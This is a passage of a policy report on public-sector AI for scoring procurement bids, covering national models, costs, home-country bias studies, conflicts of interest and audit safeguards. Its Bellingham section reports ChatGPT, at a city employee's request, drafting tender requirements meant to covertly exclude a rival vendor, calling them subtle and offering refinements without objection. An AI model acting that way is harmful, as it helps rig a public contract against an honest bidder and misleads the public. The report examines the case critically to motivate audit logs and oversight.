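Canada has had more encouraging experience with narrow tools. Its Translation Bureau set out to train a model on decades of parliamentary transcripts and the millions of documents it handles each year, partly because staff were putting potentially sensitive documents into insecure free tools, as The Logic reported. In June 2026 the government deployed a translation tool, probably the result of this project, across the public service, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Few companies could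 match the bureau's huge collection of text that professionals had already translated and checked. A procurement agency has a similar advantage if it has kept its panels' marks and reasons.

Canada's foreign ministry comes even closer to scoring bids. It uses AI to evaluate funding proposals from international aid organisations, while officials make the final decisions. The ministry shares its code with other departments. Hemmadi does not report how accurate the system is or which model it uses.

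A ministry does not need its own data centre for this work. Canada is building a shared service where departments can use and develop AI on Canadian-controlled infrastructure, and plans to expand it through 2026 and 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *GC AI Platform* (2026).

Upkeep is a greater worry. In February 2026 Shared Services expected to start offering CANChat to the rest of the public service by the end of March, but in June it was still planning an expansion that would start in July. The government is now merging the department into a new organisation, Digital Transformation Canada (Governance Matters, 2026, *Implementing AI in Government*). It also plans to spend C$1 billion on AI for the public service while cutting the service by 10 percent by 2029, according to *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026). The new organisation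 may well look after CANChat better than the old one. But a scoring model has to be maintained through changes like these, because a bidder can appeal long after the people who trained the model have moved to other jobs.

### Universities and national laboratories

Universities and national laboratories have produced the most convincing public models so far. Apertus had federal funding and the use of the Swiss public supercomputer, which has 11,000 AI chips, according to Lu and colleagues. A government without such a machine would have to rent one.

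The laboratories have also kept updating their models. Singapore has released four generations of SEA-LION since 2023, and the Swiss team has already upgraded Apertus. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, published its first Falcon models in 2023. It has since trained a 34-billion-parameter version on 4,096 chips and adapted it for Arabic.

Outsiders can inspect Apertus more thoroughly than almost any commercial model, because the team published its data and code as well as its weights. No ministry or company among the examples here has published as much.

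Keeping specialists is harder. Lu and colleagues consider strong research universities essential for attracting and training them, but warn that losing a single lead architect can delay a leading-edge project by months or even years. Doctoral students graduate, and companies can offer them far more money. Publishing the code and data reduces the damage because a new team can see how the old one did the work.

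A ministry may also want work that doesn't interest researchers. The Swiss team told Lu and colleagues that it wanted to show that responsible development need not reduce capability much, and to serve languages that other developers neglect. Singapore's main aim was to learn how to train models. None of these aims would lead a laboratory to spend three years improving how a model scores plans for road maintenance. The ministry would have to pay for that work separately and probably do much of it itself. A scoring service also needs access controls and logs that an auditor can check, but building these earns researchers little academic credit.

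Universities seldom bid to supply AI to ministries, but they work closely with companies that do. *Buy versus Build an LLM* has seven authors, one of whom works at Salesforce AI Research, and Salesforce sells software to governments. Such ties are normal in a field where researchers move between universities and industry. A laboratory that trains a scoring model should still disclose them, along with any shares it holds in companies its researchers founded.

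### Several countries together

Countries can share the cost of a model and perhaps of the staff as well. Singapore worked with partners in Thailand and Indonesia to prepare data and train SEA-LION, and the collaboration produced local versions of the model. The Singapore team told Lu and colleagues that it had not expected these versions. The arrangement seems to have worked because one country ran the project and the others contributed what they knew best.

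European governments have chosen a more ambitious plan. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed measures to strengthen the EU's capacity to produce chips, AI, cloud services and open-source technology, as Aldane reports in *European Commission tables tech sovereignty package for AI, cloud and opensource*. On December 2 the French presidency announced a joint laboratory for sovereign AI research in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The lab, called the European Future AI Lab, will be a public-private venture with over €1 billion in initial funding and should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

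The laboratory will work on models that can compete with the best American and Chinese ones, which is a different task from building a model that judges tenders reliably. It has no track record yet. If its private partners sell AI to governments, its models will raise the same conflict-of-interest objection as the partners' own models.

A smaller consortium devoted to procurement would make more sense. EU countries already follow the same procurement directive, so they could share a base model and many of the tests, and each could add its own language and national rules. Suppose ten national procurement agencies, each with 10,000 tenders a year, shared the training and staff costs estimated earlier:

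cost per country = (training and examples + staff) ÷ 10 + running costs

If ten countries shared a model built from scratch, the most expensive option, each would pay $1.3 million to $3.0 million a year, compared with $1.2 million for 24 runs of the best commercial models. The cost would be higher in practice, because ten countries would need more marked examples than one and would spend time negotiating, but sharing could still make the model affordable.

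### Companies that the state owns or hires

Canada's relationship with Cohere shows how quickly a government can become a company's funder, customer and shareholder. The table lists the main deals in Canadian dollars.

| Date | What the government did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Helped to fund Cohere's computing project | Up to $240 million |
| November 2025 | Licensed Command A for CANChat for one year | $339,000 |
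| March 2026 | Bought a year of software subscriptions for the innovation department | $965,790 |
| October 2026 | Committed to buying shares in Cohere | Up to $1.6 billion |

The March 2025 money came through the innovation minister (Government of Canada, 2025). A year later, the innovation department bought Cohere's software without a competition (CanadaBuys, *Cohere Inc. (North) for Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*). In between, Cohere was lobbying ministers and senior officials to buy its products, according to *Cohere is going big in Ottawa as government attempts major AI push* (Hemmadi, 2025). None of this is evidence that anyone broke a rule, and governments also buy from foreign developers without competition. But a company in this position could not credibly supply the model that judges a tender in which it or its rivals are bidding.

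Cohere does well on the practical questions. It has customers in many industries and can pay competitive salaries. Its Command A model runs on only two AI chips, and the government runs its copy on approved computers in Canada. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026), in *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI*, lists Cohere's commitments in return for the investment. Cohere promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs and spend at least C$1.7 billion on computing in Canada by 2030, and to keep its headquarters there. None of the listed commitments requires it to publish its training data or give the government permanent use of its weights.

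The investment will not give the government control either. Trinh (2026) puts Cohere's value at C$36 billion in *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*. If the government spends the full amount at that price:

government's share = 1.6 ÷ 36 = about 4.4 percent

The other investors include the American chipmaker Nvidia and Germany's Schwarz Group. Potter (2026) reports in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* that Cohere has also agreed to merge with the German company Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval. According to Collins, Cohere used the 2025 funding to help commission an American company, CoreWeave, to build and run its Canadian data centre. A government that chooses a domestic company for the sake of independence has to keep checking who owns the company and who runs its computers.

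France and Germany have hired companies without buying them. Lu and colleagues explain that under the partnership the two governments announced with Mistral and SAP in November 2025, Mistral supplies the models and SAP supplies the business software. Everything runs in European data centres, and a board of European nationals oversees it. This protects the governments from foreign control, but both companies still want to sell them more.

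A contract with the supplier can also require a fixed version of the model, access for auditors, and a copy of the weights for later appeals. But Lu and colleagues note that governments often keep such contracts confidential, so losing bidders may never learn what the supplier promised. Mistral and Cohere would also be unlikely to accept a ban on bidding for AI tenders that their models score, because those tenders are worth far more to them than a scoring contract. An engineering company that sells no AI might accept one.

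| Builder | People | Computers | Upkeep | Outside inspection | Sells AI to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's own team | Enough to adapt a model | Can share a government platform | At risk from cuts and reorganisations | By auditors and parliament | No, though its contractors may |
| University or national laboratory | Strong, but many leave | A public supercomputer, if the country has one | Good so far | The best, where it publishes data and code | Seldom |
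| Several countries | Can pool specialists | Can pool money and machines | Little record | Depends on their agreement | Depends on private partners |
| State-backed company | Strong | Strong | Good while the business does well | Limited | Yes |
| Private company under contract | Strong | Strong | For as long as the contract lasts | Whatever the contract allows | Yes |

### The case for public AI

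Some writers want governments to build AI for reasons beyond procurement. In an essay on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier argue that companies' models reflect their owners' interests, whether the companies are Canadian or American. They want universities and public agencies to build and run a Canadian model as public infrastructure, like roads or electricity, so that citizens can influence decisions that companies now make in secret, such as how to reduce bias and how the police may use the model. They asked the government to spend its C$2 billion computing programme on this rather than on attracting private capital. Seven months later, the government instead invested in Cohere, a Canadian AI company.

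In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American university policy group, proposed that the US government build its own data centres, models and applications alongside private ones, and regulate the AI industry like a public utility. Public staff would then understand AI well enough to judge what companies offer them. That expertise is the most important part of the proposal for procurement. It doesn't require the government to have the best model, because officials who have adapted even a small one are better able to question a company's sales claims.

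The paper's critics mostly object to something much larger than a scoring model. *The government has no business in AI*, an article from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues against a public rival to ChatGPT, which the journalist Ezra Klein had proposed. It predicts that a government model "would be obsolete before it was finished" and points to the disastrous launch of the US health insurance website Healthcare.gov.

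Falling behind commercial models is a serious problem for a public general assistant. Lu and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to public models, also warn that people will switch to other products if a public one falls behind. But Switzerland did finish Apertus, and on German official documents it performed about as well as a commercial model sixteen months older. A scoring model can be further behind than that and still be useful, provided it marks bids accurately. The ministry has to keep the same version throughout a tender anyway.

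Critics also doubt that governments can hire the right people. CEI's article points out that the government would compete for engineers with the richest companies in history. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood, an AI infrastructure engineer and former government contractor, ridicules the Vanderbilt group's hope for a "more affordable mission-driven staff". He thinks the government will keep losing specialists until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people.

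He is probably right about any attempt to match the leading companies. Switzerland and Singapore did find people to build good models, but neither tried to compete with the strongest commercial ones. A team of five that adapts an open model needs competent engineers rather than famous researchers, though even they may cost more than civil service pay scales allow. Lockwood praises the US national laboratories, which contractors such as UT-Battelle at Oak Ridge run for the government. A ministry could likewise get round its pay scales by letting a university employ the engineers.

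CEI's article adds that politicians would fight over where to put the data centres and attach costly conditions, such as union labour or American equipment. But a scoring model that runs on eight chips is too small to fight over. Hiring a private company doesn't keep politics out either, since Canada set conditions for Cohere on jobs, computing and headquarters.

Lockwood also objects to duplicating what industry has already built. Much of the software behind AI is open, including PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for training models, and governments can use it and contribute to it. He thinks it makes no sense for a government to train its own models to compete with the best ones. But a team that adapts an open-weight model with open software is doing roughly what he recommends. The only partners it needs to avoid are those that might bid for public contracts.

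His point about budgets applies to projects of any size. When Congress fails to agree on spending, parts of the US government close, and a public data centre could stand idle for days or weeks. This would be a disaster for a general assistant that many services depend on. A scoring model can usually wait, since the officials running the tender would probably not be working either. The ministry should still pay for upkeep several years ahead and leave a copy of the model with another public body.

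The case for buying commercial tools is stronger. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88 percent of the market for models that businesses use through an API. They doubt that governments can compete where a few companies already dominate, and give legal work as an example. A public model for general legal questions would therefore probably attract few users. But they see a role for public models where trust and accountability matter more than ability. Judging a tender in which those three companies might bid is a good example.

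The Vanderbilt group also claimed that public AI would be "free from conflicts of interest". Lockwood calls this absurd because politicians depend on donors and officials can abuse their power too. His objection applies to a model that scores contracts as much as to a national chatbot, and hiring better engineers would not remove these conflicts.

### Dividing the work

Several organisations can share the work. A university or national laboratory can supply and maintain the base model, as Switzerland's already do. A small team at the national procurement agency can collect the marked examples, adapt the model and run it. Another public body, such as the national auditor, should keep the test tenders and decide whether each new version is good enough, so that the builders do not assess their own work.

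If the team needs contractors, the contract should give the government the weights, the training examples, the code and enough instructions for another team to repeat the work. It should also list every company involved, including subcontractors, and the location of each company's head office. Procura's contracts show why the government should check these details before publishing them.

The public influence that Sanders and Schneier want would be easier to arrange for a scoring model than for a national assistant, because a scoring model affects suppliers most. The agency could publish its tests for bias, invite suppliers of all sizes to suggest more, and report the results before each new version is used. Small firms that write their own bids would have a particular reason to take part.

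A small government without a large laboratory or supercomputer could adapt the Swiss model Apertus with a few engineers and rented chips. According to Sanders and Schneier, Apertus already runs in data centres in Australia, Germany and Singapore. The government would depend on the Swiss team for new versions, but it could keep using the old one if the team stopped releasing them.

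## Conflicts that public ownership leaves or creates

Public ownership keeps AI companies from supplying the model that judges bids, but the government that owns it also has an interest in who wins. It may want contracts to go to domestic firms, companies it owns or businesses that support the governing party. Canada, for example, has committed to buying shares in Cohere. If a Canadian public model scored the bids for a contract Cohere was seeking, the government would own both the model and part of a bidder.

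In the ministry's tender, bid D, from a local firm, trails bid C by 4.7 points. Five extra points for being local would make D the winner, by 83.0 to 82.7.

A preference for domestic firms is often illegal. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement requires its members to treat one another's suppliers no worse than their own in the purchases it covers, and EU law forbids public buyers to discriminate against bidders from other member states. Some governments openly favour domestic firms in purchases outside these rules, for instance by adding a percentage to the price of foreign bids. Bidders can see and challenge an open preference, but a model could favour domestic firms without anyone announcing or even intending it. It might learn to do so from the scores of past panels that favoured local firms.

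### Do models favour their home countries?

Much of the evidence comes from political questions. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of press freedom in 180 countries with the expert scores in the World Press Freedom Index. The models were generally harsher than the experts, especially towards countries with a free press. The study therefore measured home bias as how far a model's rating of its own country exceeded what this harshness would predict.

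| Model | Home country | Home bias (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 11.5 |
| Gemini | United States | 9.5 |
| Qwen | China | 9.2 |
| GPT | United States | 8.1 |
| Falcon | United Arab Emirates | 1.9 |
| Mistral | France | No clear favouritism |

Falcon is the only one of the six models from a state-backed laboratory, and it favoured its home country far less than the American and Chinese models favoured theirs. That is mildly encouraging, but one model's rating of one country is very weak evidence about public models in general.

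In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put each claim about US-China disputes to the models in two opposite forms, so that a model that agrees with whatever it reads wouldn't look biased. On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and all leaned towards China. The five American models averaged +0.12, with some on each side of zero. The gap was 1.50 on Taiwan but only 0.38 on trade and tariffs. The language of the question mattered about as much as the developer's country, since all 11 models moved towards China when questioned in Mandarin, by 0.84 on average.

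Models also do not always prefer their own country's leaders. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than three Western models did, but consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi. France's Mistral did not rate Macron higher than the other models did.

Questions about companies are closer to procurement, and models' answers to them are often biased towards American firms, whoever built the model. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 more than 2,000 consumer questions. For electric cars, GPT-4o recommended American brands about 2.4 times as often as Asian ones, Gemini 4.3 times and DeepSeek 2.1 times, so even the Chinese model favoured American brands. But the questions were in English and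 open-ended, and they mostly measured which brands a model names first, whereas a ministry gives its model a fixed list of bids.

Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested a task closer to marking bids. They gave 16 open-weight models sentences that already contained the evidence for a judgement, such as one about a product's quality, and changed only the company's name. Across 1,200 companies, Western firms scored higher than firms from the Global South, in both Alibaba's and Meta's models. The average gap was small, about 0.07 standard deviations, but Google scored 0.82 above the average company and Venezuela's state oil company scored 0.59 below it.

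The models also rated products from companies listed on a stock exchange more highly than products from state-owned companies. A public model trained on similar text might therefore start with a slight bias against state-owned bidders. The government that owns the model could reasonably correct this, but would have to show that the corrected model treated all bidders equally rather than favoring state-owned ones.

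Some national differences may come from missing information. *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) found that ChatGPT was more optimistic about Chinese firms than DeepSeek was, and that its forecasts were less accurate. The difference disappeared when the researchers supplied Chinese news. A full bid also supplies information, so it might reduce this kind of bias in a tender.

None of these experiments tested a model that a government had built to judge bids. The best evidence that a government could tilt such a model comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which reports six studies of how state-controlled media reach models through their training data. In one, which covered 37 countries according to Princeton SPIA (2026), models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom.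 Because this is only a correlation, the team also ran an experiment, in which continued pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open-weight model more favourable to the Chinese government, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

Singapore used continued pretraining to teach its models regional languages. The same method could change a model's political leanings, perhaps by accident, if a government trained it mostly on ministry publications and state broadcasts. It is less clear whether this would affect the marks the model gave a road maintenance plan.

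Leaving text out of training data is also a political choice. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual European model, describes extra filtering of Russian-language text on topics where Russian law suppresses opposing views. The team had good reason, because a French government agency had exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda. But another government could use the same method to remove criticism of itself or a national company. Outsiders can distinguish these uses only if the builders publish their filters.

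### An official with a favourite

Officials can also misuse a model that has no bias of its own. In early 2025, an employee of the city of Bellingham, Washington, was looking for new utility billing software. After demonstrations from several vendors, the employee told a colleague that everyone strongly preferred one of them, VertexOne. The purchasing manager insisted on a competition, so the employee used ChatGPT to help write the tender.

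KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* (2026) describes chat logs that reporters obtained through a public records request. A city employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City", its main rival. Two of the five requirements ChatGPT generated went into the tender word for word. One of the two was at least ten years of financial viability, which would favour VertexOne as the more established company, according to ChatGPT's reply.

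ChatGPT had also mentioned that Origin's product relied partly on another company's software. The employee asked for a requirement ruling this out, then told ChatGPT to "exclude origin smart city without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT wrote one, called it subtle and offered further refinements. It never objected. At least 16 of the 350 requirements in the final document matched ChatGPT's text exactly.

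Thirteen companies bid, and the employee sat on the committee that scored them. Every member gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost. VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin's 190, although its estimated price was $2.5 million and Origin's was $1.45 million.

KNKX found no sign that the employee had a financial interest in VertexOne. It is unclear whether the slanted requirements decided the result, since the committee may simply have liked the product. The city opened an independent investigation after the reporters asked about the logs. A later Cascade PBS programme, *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*, mentions the investigation but gives no outcome.

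A sovereign model would not have prevented any of this. If Bellingham had used an accurate one to score the bids, it would have applied the slanted requirements as written. Origin would have found the result harder to challenge, because the scores would have come from a program that seemed neutral.

A government could train its model to refuse or report such requests. But the employee also asked for a requirement that vendors use a certain type of server, and that request would look innocent without the rest of the conversation. Anyone the official model refused could also use a private chatbot instead.

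Keeping the logs is probably more useful. Andrew Hamilton, a procurement fraud lawyer, told KNKX that such cases usually come to light through a whistleblower, since a biased requirement can look like a technical detail. In Bellingham, the employee's instructions to ChatGPT recorded the purpose of the requirement. Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) reports that logs also exposed a city manager in Georgia who asked ChatGPT to reword a text so that it would not sound as if the city had broken the law. A public model should keep every request in a form that officials cannot delete and auditors can search.

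### The companies that remain

A government that owns its model still relies on suppliers to build and run it. Of these, a contractor that trains the model has the most direct influence on the marks bids receive, because it chooses or prepares the training examples and could teach the model to prefer its own style of bid. It could also keep a copy of the weights. The contract should forbid both, and the ministry should use another judge for any tender in which the contractor bids.

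A cloud company has less influence on the marks but may be able to see the bids. Soofi S, for example, was trained in a Deutsche Telekom computing centre. That alone does not let the company influence the model's preferences. But if a ministry also ran the model there to judge a telecoms tender that Deutsche Telekom had bid for, it would be sending competitors' prices to the company's computers. The ministry could avoid this by running the model on its own machines. Eight chips would be enough for even a large agency.

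A chipmaker can hardly favour one bid, because its chips do the same arithmetic for all of them. It has more power over prices and deliveries, and a shortage or an export ban could stop a government from training a replacement model. The existing model would keep working, so the government could still use it to judge current tenders. The chipmaker's interest matters more when the government is buying computers, or when a company it has invested in is bidding. Nvidia, for example, has invested in Cohere.

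University spin-offs are harder to deal with. Suppose two researchers adapt the scoring model, leave to found a company that sells letter-drafting software, and bid for the ministry's contract a year later. They know which answers earn high marks, and their university may own shares in the company. A lifetime ban on bidding would be unfair and make engineers reluctant to work on the model. The ministry could instead require former staff to declare their role, and could score their tenders with a version they did not work on or with a human panel alone.

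### One judge for every tender

If every ministry uses the same model, its mistakes are repeated across government. Suppose three in ten judges, whether human panels or models, would wrongly mark down a firm for its plain writing style. If ten panels judge the firm independently, the chance that all ten mark it down is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. With a single model, there is a 30 percent chance that the firm is at a disadvantage in every tender it enters. Human panels share some prejudices too, so the real difference is smaller, but a firm that one panel misjudges can usually hope for a fairer judgment from another.

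A single judge also gives bidders a single target. A company with access to the model can write many versions of the same bid, have the model mark them all and submit the one with the highest mark. If the wording alone makes the marks vary in a bell curve, the expected gain is:

gain = standard deviation of the marks × a factor that grows with the number of drafts

The factor is about 1.5 for ten drafts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. With a standard deviation of one point, a company that tried 1,000 drafts would gain 3.2 points without improving its offer, which is more than C's lead of 2.7 points over A. Marking 1,000 drafts would cost about $50 at the running costs estimated earlier, although writing them would cost more.

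Bidders can also rehearse with a commercial model if they find out which one the ministry uses. Publishing the weights of a public model makes rehearsing easier, because a company can then do it in private and without limits on use.

Publishing the model lets outsiders look for bias without the government's permission. A foreign bidder could change the company name on thousands of test bids to see whether the marks change, and a losing firm could check whether its mark was right. Publication also gives small firms the same chance as large ones to test draft bids, while secrecy helps anyone who has a leaked copy or once worked on the model. Secrecy is also never complete, because a company that bids every month receives marks and reasons each time and can gradually learn what earns a high mark.

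A ministry could compromise by letting auditors inspect each version in confidence, then publishing it after the last tender that used it. Bidders would still practise on the old version, which would help them more if the new one was similar. If the two versions' marks for different wordings correlated at 0.6, a company would keep 60 percent of its gain, or 1.9 of the 3.2 points. The ministry can measure this correlation before each release. If it is high, changing versions offers little protection, and the ministry has to rely mainly on the officials who mark the bids first.

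Publishing a model trained on real bids could expose trade secrets, even after a delay. For such a model, the ministry should publish the base model and the tests, and let only auditors and review bodies use the final weights.

### What can an appeal decide?

In *Analysing the potential pitfalls of “AI-judication” in Public Procurement*, the Maltese lawyers Paris and Esmail doubt that an appeal can work if AI judges both the tender and the appeal. They argue that a reviewer using the same software with the same settings will get the same answer, which makes the review worthless. If the reviewer uses different software, someone has to explain why one program should have more legal authority than the other. A human reviewer does not fully satisfy them either, because that person would be overruling a technology that governments had adopted to remove human interference.

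They are right that running the same model again cannot show that its first mark was fair. A model that missed a certificate on page 140 will probably miss it again. But a reviewer can use the rerun to check narrower questions. If the archived model gives C 44 points and the ministry recorded 41, something is wrong with the record. The reviewer can also change one detail of the bid at a time. If C's mark rises by three points when its name is replaced with a local firm's, that is evidence of discrimination that no human panel could provide about itself.

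If a review body and a ministry use different models, the question of which model has authority arises only if reviewers must accept one of the two marks. The review body gets its authority from the law that created it, so it doesn't need a better model than the ministry's. Reviewers can use disagreements between the models to choose which answers to read closely. In many legal systems, they decide whether officials followed the published criteria and whether they made a serious error, rather than choosing the best bid themselves. They can also order the ministry to evaluate the bids again.

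The objection to human review is even weaker, because people would have to read only the disputed answers, and the model could still save work on every tender that nobody challenges. The main danger is that busy reviewers will defer to the model, because a wrong answer can look sound on a quick reading, as GPT-4.1's judgment did in the Polish exam.

Public ownership makes Paris and Esmail's first problem more likely. Once a government has paid for a national model, the review body will face pressure to use it too, for the same cost and security reasons as the ministry. The law should therefore bar a review body from basing its decision on the model that scored the bids, but allow it to run that model and consider the output as evidence.

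### Checks on a public judge

Before every release, the builders should run name-swap tests on old bids. The names should include local and foreign firms, state-owned and private ones, and every company that helped to build the model. A rough formula gives the number of pairs of bids the builders need:

pairs = (2.8 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ smallest gap worth finding)²

If the differences between paired marks have a standard deviation of two points, the ministry needs about 125 pairs for each comparison to have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point bias. The ministry should announce the largest acceptable gap beforehand and withhold any version that exceeds it. Countries with several official languages should also compare translations of the same bid, since Guey and colleagues found that language alone could change every model's answers.

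Even if the model passes the test, a ministry should remove the names during a real tender. Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the names with a placeholder and found no significant change in accuracy. Their texts were single sentences, so a ministry would have to confirm this on full bids.

Each tender also needs a fixed version of the model. When the tender opens, the ministry publishes a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights, the software and the instructions. Changing a single number in the files changes the code. Bidders cannot reconstruct the model from the fingerprint, but a reviewer can later check that the archived files match it. If the ministry finds a serious fault partway through, it should cancel the scoring and mark all the bids again with a new version.

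The department that is buying should not operate the model. Sanchez-Graells points out that the unit using a technology often also enforces the contract for it, and may waive safeguards or accept lower accuracy to meet its own targets. He proposes an independent regulator for AI in the public sector. A separate operator would receive the bids and the published marking guide, run the model and return the marks. The buying department could then not keep adjusting the instructions to make its preferred bidder win. Before the tender opens, the operator could also ask which known suppliers each requirement would exclude and why. In Bellingham, that question might have exposed the rule aimed at Origin. Both bodies still belong to the same government, so the operator needs a protected budget and a head whom the minister cannot easily dismiss.

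Outside auditors should have the weights, the training examples, the logs and a list of everyone who worked on the model. They can run their own name-swap tests on bids the builders have never seen, and compare awards over several years. If local firms win more often under the model than they did under human panels, the auditors should have independent experts mark a sample of those bids again, because the firms may have improved. The auditors must be free to publish their findings without the government's approval.

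The last check is an appeal to people who can overturn the result. Like the officials who score the bids, they should form a view before they see the model's mark. They need the logs and enough time before the ministry signs the contract, and they have to check whether the evidence is genuine. Robles (2026), in *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents*, reports that a US appeals board found signs of forged financial documents in a payment dispute. Neither a model nor a person can reliably detect a good forgery by rereading it, so reviewers should confirm important figures with a bank or a previous customer.
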